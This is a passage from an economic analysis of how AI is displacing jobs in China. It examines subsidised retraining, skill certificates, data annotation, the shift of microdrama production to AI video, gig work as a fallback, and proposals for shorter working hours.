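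These figures probably reflect a real shortage, since employers also pay more for the scarcest skills. Global Neighbours' *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* reports a surge in pay premiums for jobs involving large language models, although hiring overall was weaker in 2026 than in the previous two years. But a shortage of experienced engineers does not create openings for people who have just finished a short course, because an employer that can't find the right engineer may leave the post empty rather than hire a beginner.

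The machinery industry employs more than 19 million people. Its AI specialists don't understand industrial processes, and its skilled machinists don't know how to use AI, according to 每经网's *我国将加快“AI+机械”复合型人才培养* (2026). Machinists who learn to use AI might fill this gap, and could be more useful than newcomers with the same certificate. The World Economic Forum's *Lessons from Chinese business leaders about integrating AI in the workplace* gives a similar example from finance, where business staff built an AI system for their own work because they understood that work better than a separate technical team did.

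Training may therefore work best before people lose their jobs, while they can still use what they know about their industry. Zhejiang province seems to have planned on this basis. In November 2026 it announced a programme with more than 2 million training places by the end of 2028, according to 凤凰网's *3年200万人次！浙江7部门联合部署AI专项培训行动* (2026). At least 1 million are for current employees in industries AI is likely to affect. Another 250,000 are free places for groups such as rural migrants, disabled people and the unemployed.

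### Who can qualify?

Retraining is harder for beginners. PwC, the consultancy, analysed more than a billion job advertisements from six continents for *2026全球人工智能就业晴雨表* (2026). The entry-level jobs most affected by AI were seven times as likely as the least affected ones to require abilities once expected of senior staff, such as leadership and strategic thinking. The data are global, so the gap in China may differ. People usually develop these abilities over several years of working with clients and colleagues, and classroom training is a poor substitute for that experience.

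According to the World Economic Forum, the government's employment plan includes a skills scheme for 1 million young people and around 1 million internships. That is fewer than one internship for every 12 students due to graduate in 2026 alone.

Workers who learn to use AI may still lose their jobs. The video editor in Sangdan Baimu and Tang's account had already moved into AI editing when she lost her job.

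Cai expects many workers to have this problem. He supports training, and in June he called for it to become a principal channel of lifelong learning, Pekingnology reports. But in November, after the guidelines came out, he described learning to use AI as a stopgap that would suit only some groups of workers in the long run. He also doubted that jobs in which people work with AI could ever provide work for everyone. If he is right, the free AI classes in the guidelines would help people stay in their current jobs longer but would not give most of them a lasting new occupation.

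### What a certificate is worth

Employers can't easily tell what an applicant has learned, so a certificate should save them from having to test everyone. Wang concedes that Chinese skill certificates lack authority and recognition and do not transfer well between employers. The traditional system also has only five grades, which leaves skilled workers little room for promotion. *Qiushi* adds in *职业技能培训的价值在于为劳动者搭建成长通道* (2026) that training records rarely count towards formal academic or professional qualifications.

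The ministry plans more standardised exams and is introducing a system of eight grades. The exams could make certificates more credible, because an employer in Chengdu would know that an applicant from Shanghai had passed a comparable test. The extra grades help only if employers pay higher wages to workers who hold them.

Subsidy rules may also make certificates less useful to employers. In Zhejiang, trainees can claim the standard subsidy if they earn a certificate on an official list. This gives training providers a reason to choose courses that are easy to pass, whether or not employers want the skill. Zhejiang plans to test payments linked to course length, quality and employment results. That would be an improvement, though providers might then favor the applicants most likely to find work without help.

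The government wants 40 million more people to hold skill certificates by 2030, according to 无锡新传媒 in *技能“含金量”拉满，就业才有“含金量”* (2026). Officials can meet this target even if employers don't find the certificates useful.

### How well has subsidised training worked?

Wang is fairly critical of past programmes, saying that some local governments chose the courses themselves and gave too little thought to what employers needed. Wang compares this to officials serving the dishes instead of letting industry and the public order from the menu. Wang also says that advanced training receives too little investment, but that quality has improved since officials began to survey demand.

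This is the ministry's assessment of its own work, and Wang gives no employment rates for trainees. Even a high rate would prove little without a comparison group. If 70% of trainees find a job within six months, but so do 65% of similar people who had no training, the course has helped five in every 100 trainees find work in that time.

Chinese state companies laid off tens of millions of workers in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and many of those workers attended public retraining courses. *Evaluating Job Training in Two Chinese Cities*, by Benu Bidani and colleagues (2009), compared retrained workers with similar people who had not taken part. Retraining helped people find work in Wuhan but had little effect in Shenyang, and the paper questioned whether the spending had been worthwhile overall. The study is old and covers a different kind of worker, but it gives reason not to assume that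 similar courses will work equally well everywhere.

### Data annotators and AI trainers

Government policy also promotes retraining for jobs that AI creates, such as data annotator and AI trainer. Annotators label images, text or recordings so that a model can learn from them. Trainers do a wider range of work, which can include testing a model and correcting its answers. The General Office wants demand for AI trainers to grow.

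About 500 annotators work at a centre in Lüliang, a mountainous part of Shanxi province. Xinhua reports that they mark road signs for self-driving systems, sort pictures of crop pests and diseases, and label the parts of surgical instruments. The company's head says the industry needs more annotators with suitable skills. Growth in Zhaopin's advertisements for such roles partly supports this, but 500 jobs is a small number.

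The social media users Farquharson cites complain of low pay, repetitive tasks, poor career prospects and training certificates that employers don't value. These complaints are anecdotal, and unhappy workers have more reason to post than satisfied ones. Farquharson's summary also gives no pay figures. The complaint about certificates is still credible because the labour minister says much the same, and the complaint about repetitive tasks fits the work in Lüliang.

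Some jobs in the field pay well. Zhou, the worker in the Hangzhou court case, earned 25,000 yuan a month, but that was for a supervisory job at a technology company in a rich city, so it is a poor guide to wages in Lüliang. Zhou's dismissal also shows the risk of automation.

Annotation is exposed to AI because a model that has learned from enough labelled pictures of road signs can label many new ones itself, and people only need to correct its mistakes. If this lets each annotator handle five times as many pictures, demand for labelled pictures must also grow fivefold to keep the same number of people in work. New uses of AI might create that much demand for a while, but models could learn to produce each new kind of label in the same way.

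Annotation may also suit different people from those AI displaces. Yi Junjian (易君健) and colleagues (2025) report in *人工智能时代劳动力市场理论与结构计量研究* that better-paid occupations are more exposed to AI. A steady labelling job may be an improvement for someone in rural Shanxi with few other choices, but it would probably mean a large pay cut and a move for a programmer dismissed in Beijing.

A pay cut of this kind would reduce the benefit of retraining for the whole economy. In the earlier example of AI layoffs, demand would grow if half of the displaced workers found jobs at their old pay, but fall by about 10 if those jobs paid half as much.

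### Ten million places a year

The government hopes to subsidise more than 10 million training places in 2026, which is close to the usual rate. The plan for 2025 to 2027 includes at least 30 million places, according to *Qiushi* in *职业技能培训要让“产业和群众点菜”* (2026), and the plan for 2026 to 2030 includes more than 50 million. Both average about 10 million a year. So far, the government has adapted the content of training to AI more than it has increased the number of places.

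At that rate, it would take seven years to provide one place for each of the 70 million workers whom Citi considers at risk of displacement. The comparison is only rough, for several reasons:

- The government counts enrolments, so one person who takes three courses uses three places.
- Many places are for people whom AI does not threaten, or for subjects such as elderly care.
- Citi's figure measures exposure and has no date.
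- A place can be a week-long introduction or a much longer course.

If the losses were spread evenly over ten years, 7 million people a year would need help, so there may be enough training places. It is much less certain that displaced workers would get those places, or that the courses would be long enough to prepare them for a new occupation.

### The funding gap

Farquharson reports a gap in funding for retraining but does not estimate its size, which depends mostly on the kind of training. The prices in this table are illustrative.

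| Training for 7 million people a year | Cost per person (yuan) | Annual total (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| One-week course | 2,000 | 14 billion |
| Six-month course | 10,000 | 70 billion |
| Six-month course with living support of 2,000 yuan a month | 22,000 | 154 billion |

Living support makes up more than half of the cost in the last row. Without it, many people with rent or a mortgage could not study for six months and would have to take the first job available. Liu Enzhi, a scholar at Tsinghua University, told Yicai Global that China should help affected workers secure a stable income during the transition.

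For comparison, China paid out 800 million yuan in skills-upgrading subsidies in the first quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua, which would be 3.2 billion yuan over a full year. The most expensive option in the table would cost almost 50 times as much. Total spending on training is higher than 3.2 billion, however, because that figure covers only one type of subsidy.

Even so, 154 billion yuan is only about 0.1% of China's GDP, and the central government could pay it. The economists' doubts about funding are more convincing about local governments, which have to organise the courses and have less room to borrow. The General Office gave them no new money for training in the guidelines. The departments behind the November policy on technical schools also acknowledge that the schools need more secure funding.

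Zhejiang plans to pay for retraining by combining employment subsidies, industry development funds, special grants, companies' own education budgets and money left over from an earlier skills campaign. Most of these sources already have other uses, and the leftover money is a one-time source. Zhejiang is among China's richest provinces, so poorer ones that want to attract data-labelling work may find it harder to pay for the training.

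Employers could contribute more, but many have good reasons not to. Suppose a company spends 10,000 yuan on training that makes an employee worth 4,000 yuan more to it each year. The company needs two and a half years to recover the money. If the employee leaves after one year, the company loses 6,000 yuan and a competitor gains a trained worker for nothing. Wang lists the fear that trained employees will leave among the main causes of low spending on training. Small firms may also lack teachers and space, according to *职业技能培训要激活企业主体作用* (*Qiushi*, 2026).

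AI makes the problem worse when an employer expects to eliminate the job, because the company has little to gain from preparing its staff to work elsewhere. According to Stephen G., the Beijing arbitrators who ruled for Liu, the map data collector, said employers in this position should first consider retraining, a transfer or a change of contract. That advice gives companies a legal reason to offer training, but only when they would otherwise dismiss someone and might have to defend the decision.

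### Skills accounts

Farquharson reports a proposal for "skills accounts" that would combine contributions from the state, employers and workers. The key points do not name the proposer or set contribution rates. Workers could keep their training money when they change jobs. If every employer had to contribute, companies that train their staff would also have less reason to fear competitors that don't.

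The drawback is that people without an employer would receive less. In this illustration, every worker earns 6,000 yuan a month, and each contributor pays 1%, or 60 yuan.

| Account holder | Paid in each month (yuan) | Balance after one year (yuan) | Balance after five years (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, with all three contributing | 180 | 2,160 | 10,800 |
| Self-employed courier, with the state contributing | 120 | 1,440 | 7,200 |
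| Self-employed courier, if the state only matches employers | 60 | 720 | 3,600 |
| Graduate who has not found work | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The accounts would also grow slowly. An employee who lost a job after one year could pay for a short course but not for six months of study, and the surveyed economists expect many of the job losses to come soon. Couriers and graduates would have even less, though they may need training more than people with secure jobs.

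The contributions would also slightly raise the cost of employing each worker, making AI a little more attractive by comparison, and leave workers with less to spend. These effects would be small at 1% of pay, but they would matter more at higher rates in an economy with weak demand.

The state could solve the timing problem by putting money into every account at the start. Singapore does something similar, giving SkillsFuture credits to adult citizens whether or not they have an employer. In China, an opening credit of 5,000 yuan for each of the 12.7 million graduates of 2026 would cost 63.5 billion yuan. The accounts would then help the people whom an employer-based scheme leaves out, but the state would pay much of the cost it had hoped to share.

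## AI-made video as a source of jobs

State media also promote AI video-making as a new occupation. Farquharson notes that *People's Daily* featured it, along with data labelling, in a series on stabilising employment. The industry is a useful test of whether state-backed AI sectors create lasting work, because AI took over most of its output within months, and the jobs AI removed and those it added are both visible.

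The main product of AI-made video is the microdrama, a serial made for phones. Episodes usually last a minute or two, and a complete story of 60 to 100 episodes is about as long as a feature film. Microdramas have more than 850 million users in China, and the market exceeded 100 billion yuan in 2025, about twice the cinema box office.

### From film set to prompt

A live-action microdrama needs actors, extras and a crew for directing, camera, lighting, costumes, make-up, props and sound. The Peking University report *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告* (张, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual crew at 60 to 90 people and the shoot at five to ten days.

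In February 2026, ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese version, Douyin, released Seedance 2.0. This model generates realistic video for about 1 yuan per second, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Short-Drama Boom Was Built on Speed. Then AI Got Faster*. McCarthy and Jiang, in *Quiet on set. How AI transformed China's microdrama scene*, describe how a start-up in Jinan uses such tools:

1. The team shortens a novel or script and adds suspense.
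2. It designs the characters and settings, which replaces casting and the search for locations.
3. It plans the shots in a storyboard.
4. Workers known as "card-pullers" write prompts and generate each clip repeatedly until one suits the scene.
5. Editors join the clips together.

One production firm told McCarthy and Jiang that five people can make an ordinary 120-minute drama with AI in about a week, for some 15,000 yuan. Much of the saving is in wages. In Yicai's *China's Mini-Drama Film Bases Feel Pressure as Producers Pivot to AI*, a producer in Xi'an says that an 80-episode series had cost roughly 400,000 yuan, of which more than 300,000 went to actors.

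Sixth Tone reports that Zhoutu Culture, a producer in Zhengzhou, opened an AI studio with 50 people while its full-time staff fell from more than 500 to around 200. If the 200 include the studio, the company added 50 jobs and lost about 350 others. One Zhoutu director knew around ten live-action directors who could move to AI work for about 30% less pay, and eight of them did.

### Grants, vouchers and platform money

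Local governments support AI microdramas mainly through grants and cheaper computing.

| Place | Support | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | Grants after release | Up to 30% of costs, with limits of 30,000 yuan per ten minutes and 2 million yuan per drama |
| Shanghai | Help with computing power, access to AI models, training data and staff training | Not stated |
| Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area | Vouchers for computing power and AI models | Not stated |

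The Shenzhen scheme took effect on 13 March 2026 and runs for three years, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Measures to support microdramas (2026-2029)* (2026). The city's application guide reserves the full 2 million yuan for dramas shown on national or provincial television. Dramas shown only on ordinary streaming platforms can receive up to 1 million yuan if they have at least 100 million views. The city asks applicants how many insured employees they have, but sets no minimum. A drama that cost 15,000 yuan could receive at most 4,500 yuan. Shenzhen also subsidises live-action filming in the city.

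The other two schemes appear in the Shanghai government's *Shanghai to support quality development of AI-powered micro dramas* (2026) and People's Daily's *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026).

Private platforms have had more influence on jobs. Caixin's *How AI Took Over China's Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026) reports that ByteDance invested 2.5 billion yuan in 2025 and guaranteed producers 200,000 to 350,000 yuan per title through Hongguo, its microdrama app. In late February 2026, Hongguo cancelled these guarantees for mid-tier live-action producers. Seedance 2.0 came out only that month, so AI can't explain all of the lost work. An actor interviewed in Jiang's *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions* (2026) also blamed lower investment across the film industry.

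State media coverage is often favourable. Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026) opens with a series that has drawn more than 4 billion views and was made by six people, including a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery worker. But the article also reports that most AI dramas lose money.

### What the figures count

| Figure | Who produced it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 in the first quarter of 2026, about 122,000 of them AI-made | China Netcasting Services Association | Microdramas released |
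| About 550,000 in the first ten months, over 94% AI-made | National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA), the broadcasting regulator | Microdramas released |
| 0.5% | An executive at the technology company Kunlun Tech | "Hits" among the 490,000 microdramas released in nine months |
| 1.3% | DataEye, an analytics firm | AI dramas that reached 50 million views, its threshold for breaking even |

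The often-quoted 75% fall in early 2026 is harder to trace. Chan and Fu, citing only "Chinese media reports", say the number of live-action series fell by 75% in the first quarter from a year earlier. The OECD's *AI-Generated Short Dramas Cause Addiction and Job Loss in China* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, applies the figure to live-action filming. King of Computer Media's *China's micro-drama industry faces a harsh winter* (2026) applies it to shoots that started in Hengdian, a town in Zhejiang with China's largest film studios.

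The Hengdian version is the most specific and probably the original. The regulator's totals don't show such a large national fall in releases. Its ten-month figure for 2026 is 17 times the 2025 total, which implies about 32,000 releases in 2025. Up to 33,000 of the 2026 titles were not AI-made, so live-action releases may not have fallen.

Filming and release figures can differ because a drama can come out months after the shoot. Crews shot 4,016 short dramas in Hengdian in 2025, according to 新民周刊 (2026), a Shanghai magazine. When its reporter returned in the summer of 2026, there were fewer crews than three years earlier. A Xi'an executive quoted by Caixin estimated that live-action production had dropped by 70% to 80%. A fall of about three-quarters at the main filming bases is therefore credible.

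Lu Yan (2026), in *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas*, cites the netcasting association's count of 86,000 live-action releases in the second quarter. The regulator's figures imply fewer than 43,000 in the first eight months of the year, so the two bodies must be counting differently. Sixth Tone attributes part of the rebound to the return of shelved projects, which would not have required new filming.

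### Actors' pay

No survey measures how far actors' pay has fallen, but individual actors describe large drops. Luo Haoyu, an actor in Zhengzhou, told Sixth Tone that his monthly income had dropped from around 20,000 yuan to 5,000. Actors in Hengdian told McCarthy and Jiang about offers of 300 yuan a day for leading roles that used to pay thousands.

The boom had inflated some of the earlier pay. In late 2023 leading actors earned about 1,000 to 2,000 yuan a day, 新民周刊 reports, and by 2025 one large production was paying 70,000. Even so, some actors' pay has since fallen well below the 2023 level.

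Some actors can license their faces to AI producers. *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses* (Tang, 2026) reports typical fees of 500 to 1,500 yuan per project for unknown performers. Bulk buyers can license 50 faces for 10,000 yuan, or 200 yuan each, with permanent rights to use them in one drama. An actor would need several licences a month at the typical fee to replace even Luo's reduced income, and fees are likely to fall as producers collect more faces.

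### Oversupply and backlash

The evidence of oversupply is strong. By DataEye's measure, 98.7% of AI dramas lose money. Prices for production work have also collapsed. Tan Chen, the student who founded the Jinan start-up, used to charge 1,000 yuan per minute and now sees projects offered at 150. That would cut the revenue from a 120-minute drama from 120,000 yuan to 18,000, barely more than the 15,000 that the other firm spends on making one.

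The audience backlash that Farquharson reports is real but limited. Viewers complain about repetitive plots and artificial faces, and some people have found their own likeness in dramas they never agreed to appear in. Yet The Ankler reports that dramas with "digital human" actors rose from 7% to 38% of China's top titles in a year. In ChinaTechNews' *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026), Oksana, an actress who lost most of her work to AI, said she was "obsessed" with AI dramas. Viewers seem to reject many bad dramas but not AI itself.

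### Support for human actors

The NRTA announced a plan for higher-quality microdramas in April 2026, and its first rules dedicated to the sector took effect on 1 September. On 17 September, NRTA official Wang Xiaoliang called live-action dramas "the mainstay of quality productions", according to Xinhua's *China backs live-action dramas as AI-made micro-dramas dominate releases* (2026). Wang said the authorities would guide platforms to create separate sections for live-action dramas and would provide financial support.

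The binding requirements mostly concern content and rights. AI dramas must carry labels, and producers need consent to use a person's face or voice. In November the NRTA called on platforms to have people review all content before release and began a two-month campaign against shoddy, vulgar and formulaic dramas. None of the reported measures requires producers to hire a minimum number of human actors.

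Much of the money comes from the platforms. Xinhua's *Chinese social media giant steps up investment in micro-drama industry* (2026) reports that Douyin's parent group promised 500 million yuan for live-action dramas in April, then in May promised more than 1.5 billion for the year. At Hongguo's current guarantee of about 300,000 yuan per live-action project, 1.5 billion would pay for 5,000 dramas, far fewer than the roughly 32,000 released in 2025.

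Farquharson reads this support as a partial adjustment after a period of experimentation, similar to how China has handled overcapacity in other industries. Usually, officials and investors rush into a favoured sector, and producers make more than they can sell and cut prices until few earn a profit. The central government then restrains low-quality production but continues to back the sector.

The evidence mostly supports this reading. At the September news conference, officials also promised to use AI to expand microdrama exports, and Beijing was still offering computing vouchers in November. But the NRTA is a content regulator, so vulgar plots and the use of people's faces without permission would have concerned it even if every drama had made money.

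### Counting the jobs

张 and colleagues estimate that microdramas directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025: 450,000 in production teams, 32,000 main actors and 207,000 extras. They estimate another 1.34 million jobs in businesses such as hotels and equipment rental, using a multiplier from research on other cultural industries. These figures are modelled because there are no official employment statistics for the sector.

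They also overstate the number of full-time jobs. The same report puts direct work at 36.85 million days, or about 53 days per person. At 250 working days a year, that equals roughly 147,000 full-time jobs.

Days of work are therefore a better unit for comparing losses with gains. If AI dramas keep coming out at their average rate for the first ten months of 2026, there will be about 620,000 in a year. Each drama provides 35 days of work if a team of five makes it in a week, or three days if one person makes it in three days.

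| Change in days of work per year | Five people for a week per AI drama | One person for three days per AI drama |
|---|---|---|
| Live-action work falls by half | +3.3 million | −16.6 million |
| Live-action work falls by three-quarters | −5.9 million | −25.8 million |

The first column is an overestimate, since many AI dramas are shorter than 120 minutes. Even so, it suggests that AI production could have replaced much of the lost work at first, because output grew quickly. But the new jobs suit different people. A lighting technician can't easily become a card-puller, and an extra has even fewer transferable skills.

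The second column plausibly shows what happens as the tools improve. Caixin reports that production of animated dramas moved from six-person teams to one-person companies within three months. Card-pulling jobs are especially vulnerable because they exist only as long as models fail to produce the right clip on the first attempt.

The jobs also depend on platform money. Tang reports that Hongguo guarantees about 100,000 yuan for an AI project, which covers the cost of a low-budget drama even if nobody watches it. If Hongguo withdrew this guarantee, as it did for many live-action producers, most teams would have to rely on audience revenue, which few of them earn. Ending Shenzhen's grants would matter less, since they go mainly to dramas that have already succeeded.

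### Does cheaper production widen the market?

Gong Yu, chief executive of the streaming company iQiyi, expects cheaper production to create far more work for creators. In 杨's (2026) interview, *爱奇艺CEO龚宇：AI长片今秋或现爆款*, Gong cites the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. Gong argues that if the cost of content falls to a tenth or a twentieth, the number of creators will rise at least tenfold.

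He is right about output. Microdramas came out about 20 times as fast in 2026 as in 2025. AI has also allowed people who could never have paid for a film crew to make videos. Lu Yan profiles one, an office worker who now earns several times his old salary from AI videos.

Revenue has grown much more slowly. People's Daily cites a forecast that the industry's output value will exceed 120 billion yuan in 2026, compared with a market of just over 100 billion in 2025. The two totals may not cover exactly the same things, but any growth is tiny compared with a twentyfold increase in titles. Viewers' time is also limited, and users of microdrama apps were already watching two hours a day in August 2025. Exports could bring in new viewers, but AI also does much of the translation and dubbing they require.

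### How typical is the industry?

Microdramas are a poor guide to how fast AI will spread in other industries. The product is entirely digital, errors in a clip don't injure anyone, and ByteDance controls both a leading video model and the main platform. A hospital or factory can't replace its staff with a software subscription in three months. Most actors and crew work from project to project, so producers could stop hiring them without the dismissals that Chinese courts have ruled unlawful.

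The industry also has only 690,000 workers, about 0.1% of everyone employed in China, so even a total collapse would barely affect national unemployment.

AI-made video is more informative about other AI jobs that the state promotes, such as data labelling. In both fields, newcomers can learn quickly and better models can take over the work. A rapid increase in output is therefore a poor guide to how many people will still have work a few years later. Some of those who lost work in microdramas have already turned to jobs that AI did not create. Liu Yuzhan, an actor with a mortgage who used to book four roles a month, now also delivers food.

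## Flexible work as a fallback

Driving and delivery are easy to take up, so many people turn to them when they lose other work. Bao Zhang, a software tester, lost his job and began driving for a ride-hailing app in Beijing in 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China's booming gig economy masks job market pain, strains welfare system* (2026). Some economists in the Sinification survey see such work as a safety net until new jobs appear, while others expect people to get stuck in it.

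### Who counts as a flexible worker

The official category of flexible employment covers self-employed people, part-time workers and those in "new forms of employment", according to the State Council's *China to bolster flexible employment* (2020). Beijing's labour bureau, in its own rules, defines the last group as people who find work through platforms for e-commerce, ride-hailing, food delivery or parcels but have no labour relationship with the companies that run them. Two couriers who do the same round can therefore be classified differently if only one has a labour contract.

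Chinese law limits part-time work to an average of four hours a day and 24 hours a week for one employer. Shopkeepers and platform drivers have no such limit, so a "flexible" worker may work far longer hours than an office employee.

| Date | Number of flexible workers | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 200 million | Official |
| End of 2024 | 240 million, of whom about 84 million work through platforms | Cited by Guosheng Securities, a brokerage |
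| December 2025 | More than 200 million | State Council report to the legislature |
| 2025 | 280 million | China New Employment Forms Research Center, a think tank |
| 2026 | 320 million | Forecast by the same think tank |

The State Council's figure comes from China Daily's *Social security covers more gig workers* (2025), and the brokerage's comes from Huanqiu. Platform workers make up only 35% of the brokerage's total. The other 156 million or so are mostly small traders, stallholders and casual or part-time staff, who rarely come up in the debate about AI.

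The official number is a rounded minimum that has hardly changed since 2021. The commentator Li Zhide (李志德) says the think tank's estimates come from a study that used 28,450 valid survey responses, other data and fieldwork. Li warns against joining figures from different reports into one series.

The forecast of 320 million, which implies growth of 14% in a year, is also hard to reconcile with the think tank's own figures for 2025. These show the number of food-delivery riders and parcel couriers growing by only 3% to 6%, and the number of ride-hailing drivers falling, according to Caixin's *China’s Gig Economy Boom Cools, Widening a Blue-Collar Divide* (2026). Other kinds of flexible work would have to grow very fast to make up the difference. An AI-generated digest published with the article puts the number of ride-hailing drivers at 37 million, about one in 20 workers in China, so the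 count probably includes many people who drive only occasionally.

Flexible workers count as employed, so the urban unemployment rate stays the same if a programmer becomes a courier. The National Bureau of Statistics publishes that rate from a monthly household survey, but it publishes no monthly figure for flexible work.

### A bridge or a trap

Farquharson names no economist for either position, but several have published similar views. Zhang Jie of Renmin University, who welcomed the October guidelines, expects growing service industries to absorb workers, though he was speaking of services in general. Analysts at Guosheng Securities are more enthusiastic about flexible work itself. They think platform jobs, once a "reservoir" for spare labour, are now changing the whole labour market, and they point to new occupations such as pet care and accompanying patients to hospital. They add that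 poor social security and unclear career paths still hold these jobs back.

Cai Fang is closer to the pessimists. In a 2024 essay, he wrote that displaced workers could end up in worse-paid, less secure work. According to Pekingnology, he said in June 2026 that labour institutions should protect people outside conventional employment and be able to scrutinise the algorithms that manage them. Frederic Neumann, HSBC's Asia economist, told AsiaOne that gig jobs lack the pay and security many Chinese people expect, which holds back consumption and growth.

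The two sides could agree about what a delivery job is like today and still disagree about how long people will stay in it. A programmer who makes deliveries for six months between office jobs loses some income, but one who does so for six years would probably lose their career, and the economy would lose the use of their skills.

There is little evidence on how long people stay in flexible work. In a survey in Linyi, Shandong, 58.3% of workers in new forms of employment had done the job for less than a year, according to the National Bureau of Statistics (2026). This is consistent with flexible work being a bridge to standard jobs, but also with a recent influx of people who had no other options. According to Caixin's digest, 22% of food-delivery riders left each month in 2025, down from 27.5% in 2024. This turnover creates openings for newcomers even when the total number of riders isn't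 growing. The departures would support the optimists if the riders had found standard jobs, but many may have switched to another app.

### How many more people can it take?

Demand for flexible workers was still growing in 2025. Caixin's *China’s Gig Economy Grows as Demographics Shift, Labor Market Tightens* (2026) cites a report by Jinan University and Zhaopin in which job advertisements for new forms of employment rose 15.1%, while the number of people looking for such work rose 11%.

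The number of people who might need these jobs is also manageable if they arrive slowly. If the 70 million jobs in Citi's estimate disappeared over ten years and half the workers turned to platforms, 3.5 million people would join them each year. That is about 4% of the 84 million platform workers at the end of 2024, so orders would have to grow by roughly 4% a year to keep everyone as busy as before. The same losses over two years would require orders to grow by about 20% a year.

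Newcomers also tend to crowd into the easiest occupations to enter. Suppose 100,000 drivers in a city share 1.5 million orders a day. Each driver earns 25 yuan per order and pays 150 yuan a day to rent a car.

| Situation | Orders per driver per day | Daily income after car rental (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 drivers | 15 | 225 |
| 20% more drivers, same number of orders | 12.5 | 162.5 |
| 20% more drivers, and 20% more orders | 15 | 225 |

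If the number of drivers rises and nothing else changes, orders per driver fall by about 17%. Income falls more, by about 28%, because the rental costs the same even when there are fewer passengers. A cut in pay per order would reduce income further.

A driver can try to make up the loss by working longer. Someone who used to work 10 hours would now need 12 to get 15 orders. But if every driver did this, the city would still have only 1.5 million orders, and each driver would spend two more hours waiting for the same 12.5 orders. Lower fares or shorter waits might attract some extra passengers, but people who have lost their jobs, or fear they will, take fewer taxis.

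Ride-hailing in China shows signs of such crowding. According to Caixin's digest, Shenzhen's transport bureau warned that the market was saturated and daily orders were low. The digest puts drivers' average income at 6,215 yuan a month, after a decline of 1.7% a year. Bao Zhang works from 7 am until nearly midnight and earns about 6,000 yuan a month after vehicle rental and charging. If he drives 26 days a month, he makes roughly 14 yuan an hour, including breaks and waiting.

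Food delivery has paid better, with riders earning an average of 8,325 yuan a month. Their income had grown by 10.5% a year over three years. The digest's figures imply an average white-collar income of about 8,480 yuan, so a laid-off office worker who becomes a rider may not take a large pay cut at first. The comparison leaves out working hours, accidents and the cost of a scooter. Part of the demand in 2025 also came from intense competition for customers among delivery companies. Parcel couriers earned much less, at 6,360 yuan.

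Workers' prospects also depend on how customers rate them. Drivers in Guangzhou with reputation scores above 603 on Didi, the largest ride-hailing platform, earned 26% more a week than those below 563. Someone who starts driving after losing another job is likely to begin with a low score.

The authorities seem aware that people may expect too much of these jobs. In April 2026 Xinhua published opinions, approved by the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, that treat platform-based workers as a separate group. Their aims include more standardised labour practices by 2027, according to a translation in Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics. According to Huanqiu, officials should also publish information about the industry under the opinions, so that workers form reasonable expectations of pay.

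### Robotaxis and the Wuhan dispute

Flexible work is also exposed to AI. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, could take orders from people who are driving because they lost another job. If robotaxis took 10% of the orders in the crowded city above, each driver would be left with 11.25 orders a day and about 131 yuan after rental. That income is 42% lower than before the newcomers and robotaxis arrived.

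The dispute over Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan began in an already crowded market. Sheehan recounts that a local taxi company published a letter in late June 2024 about its shrinking margins and its drivers' falling income. Most of the letter was about ride-hailing apps, which had brought in many human competitors, but the passages on robotaxis drew the attention, especially the charge that technology companies were "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. About two weeks later, a robotaxi struck a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt. Opinion on the accident was divided, but the rice bowl phrase spread widely on social media.

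Someone in Chinese policy circles told Sheehan that taxi drivers had also organised a "strike", repeatedly hailing robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until they paralysed the service. Sheehan found no record of this online and thinks it may be a rumour or a misunderstanding, or that censors may have removed any mention of it. A strike would help explain why a short online controversy had such an effect on officials, who pay close attention to collective action.

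The pause in robotaxi approvals that followed suggests the authorities value driving as a fallback. But the pause did not address competition from other drivers, the taxi company's main complaint.

Freelance office work is an even weaker fallback for displaced translators and designers, since ChatGPT's arrival had already lowered pay for such work by mid-2023. Acting is no safer. In *China's gig economy is an employment reservoir* (He, 2026), Yu Shutian, a microdrama actress with a master's degree in directing, says that AI can quietly replace minor actors at any moment.

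### Fewer jobs or shorter hours

If AI reduces the amount of work, society could in principle share what is left by giving everyone a shorter working week. The pessimists in the survey expect the number of jobs to shrink instead. An example shows why employers would tend to cut jobs rather than hours. Suppose AI cuts the work at a company of 100 people by 20%. Each employee earns 8,000 yuan a month for a 40-hour week and costs the company another 1,000 yuan in training, equipment and administration, regardless of hours.

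| What the company does | Employees | Monthly pay each (yuan) | Monthly cost (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 100 | 8,000 | 900,000 |
| Cuts 20 jobs | 80 | 8,000 | 720,000 |
| Introduces a 32-hour week with lower pay | 100 | 6,400 | 740,000 |
| Introduces a 32-hour week at full pay | 100 | 8,000 | 900,000 |

A shorter week at full pay saves the company nothing. At lower pay, it costs only 20,000 yuan a month more than cutting jobs, and severance could make it the cheaper choice for a while. If the 20 workers had each been there for three years, dismissing them would cost 480,000 yuan, which the company would need two years to recover. But it can avoid severance by not replacing people who leave.

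Employees may not want to share the work either. The 80 who expect to keep their jobs would each give up 1,600 yuan a month to save 20 colleagues' jobs, and the best of them could leave for an employer that pays a full wage.

Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li propose a planned reduction in statutory hours, which would solve part of this problem because competitors would have to shorten their week too. The first obstacle is enforcement. Chinese law allows a 40-hour week plus up to 36 hours of overtime a month, or about 48 hours a week, but manufacturing workers average 58.3, according to Caixin's digest. Enforcing the current limit would mean hiring about 20% more people to work the same total hours.

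Many of those workers depend on overtime. One electronics worker had a base salary of about 2,450 yuan and needed overtime to reach 4,000 to 5,000. Shorter hours would take away much of that income unless hourly pay rose, and higher pay would give the factory another reason to automate.

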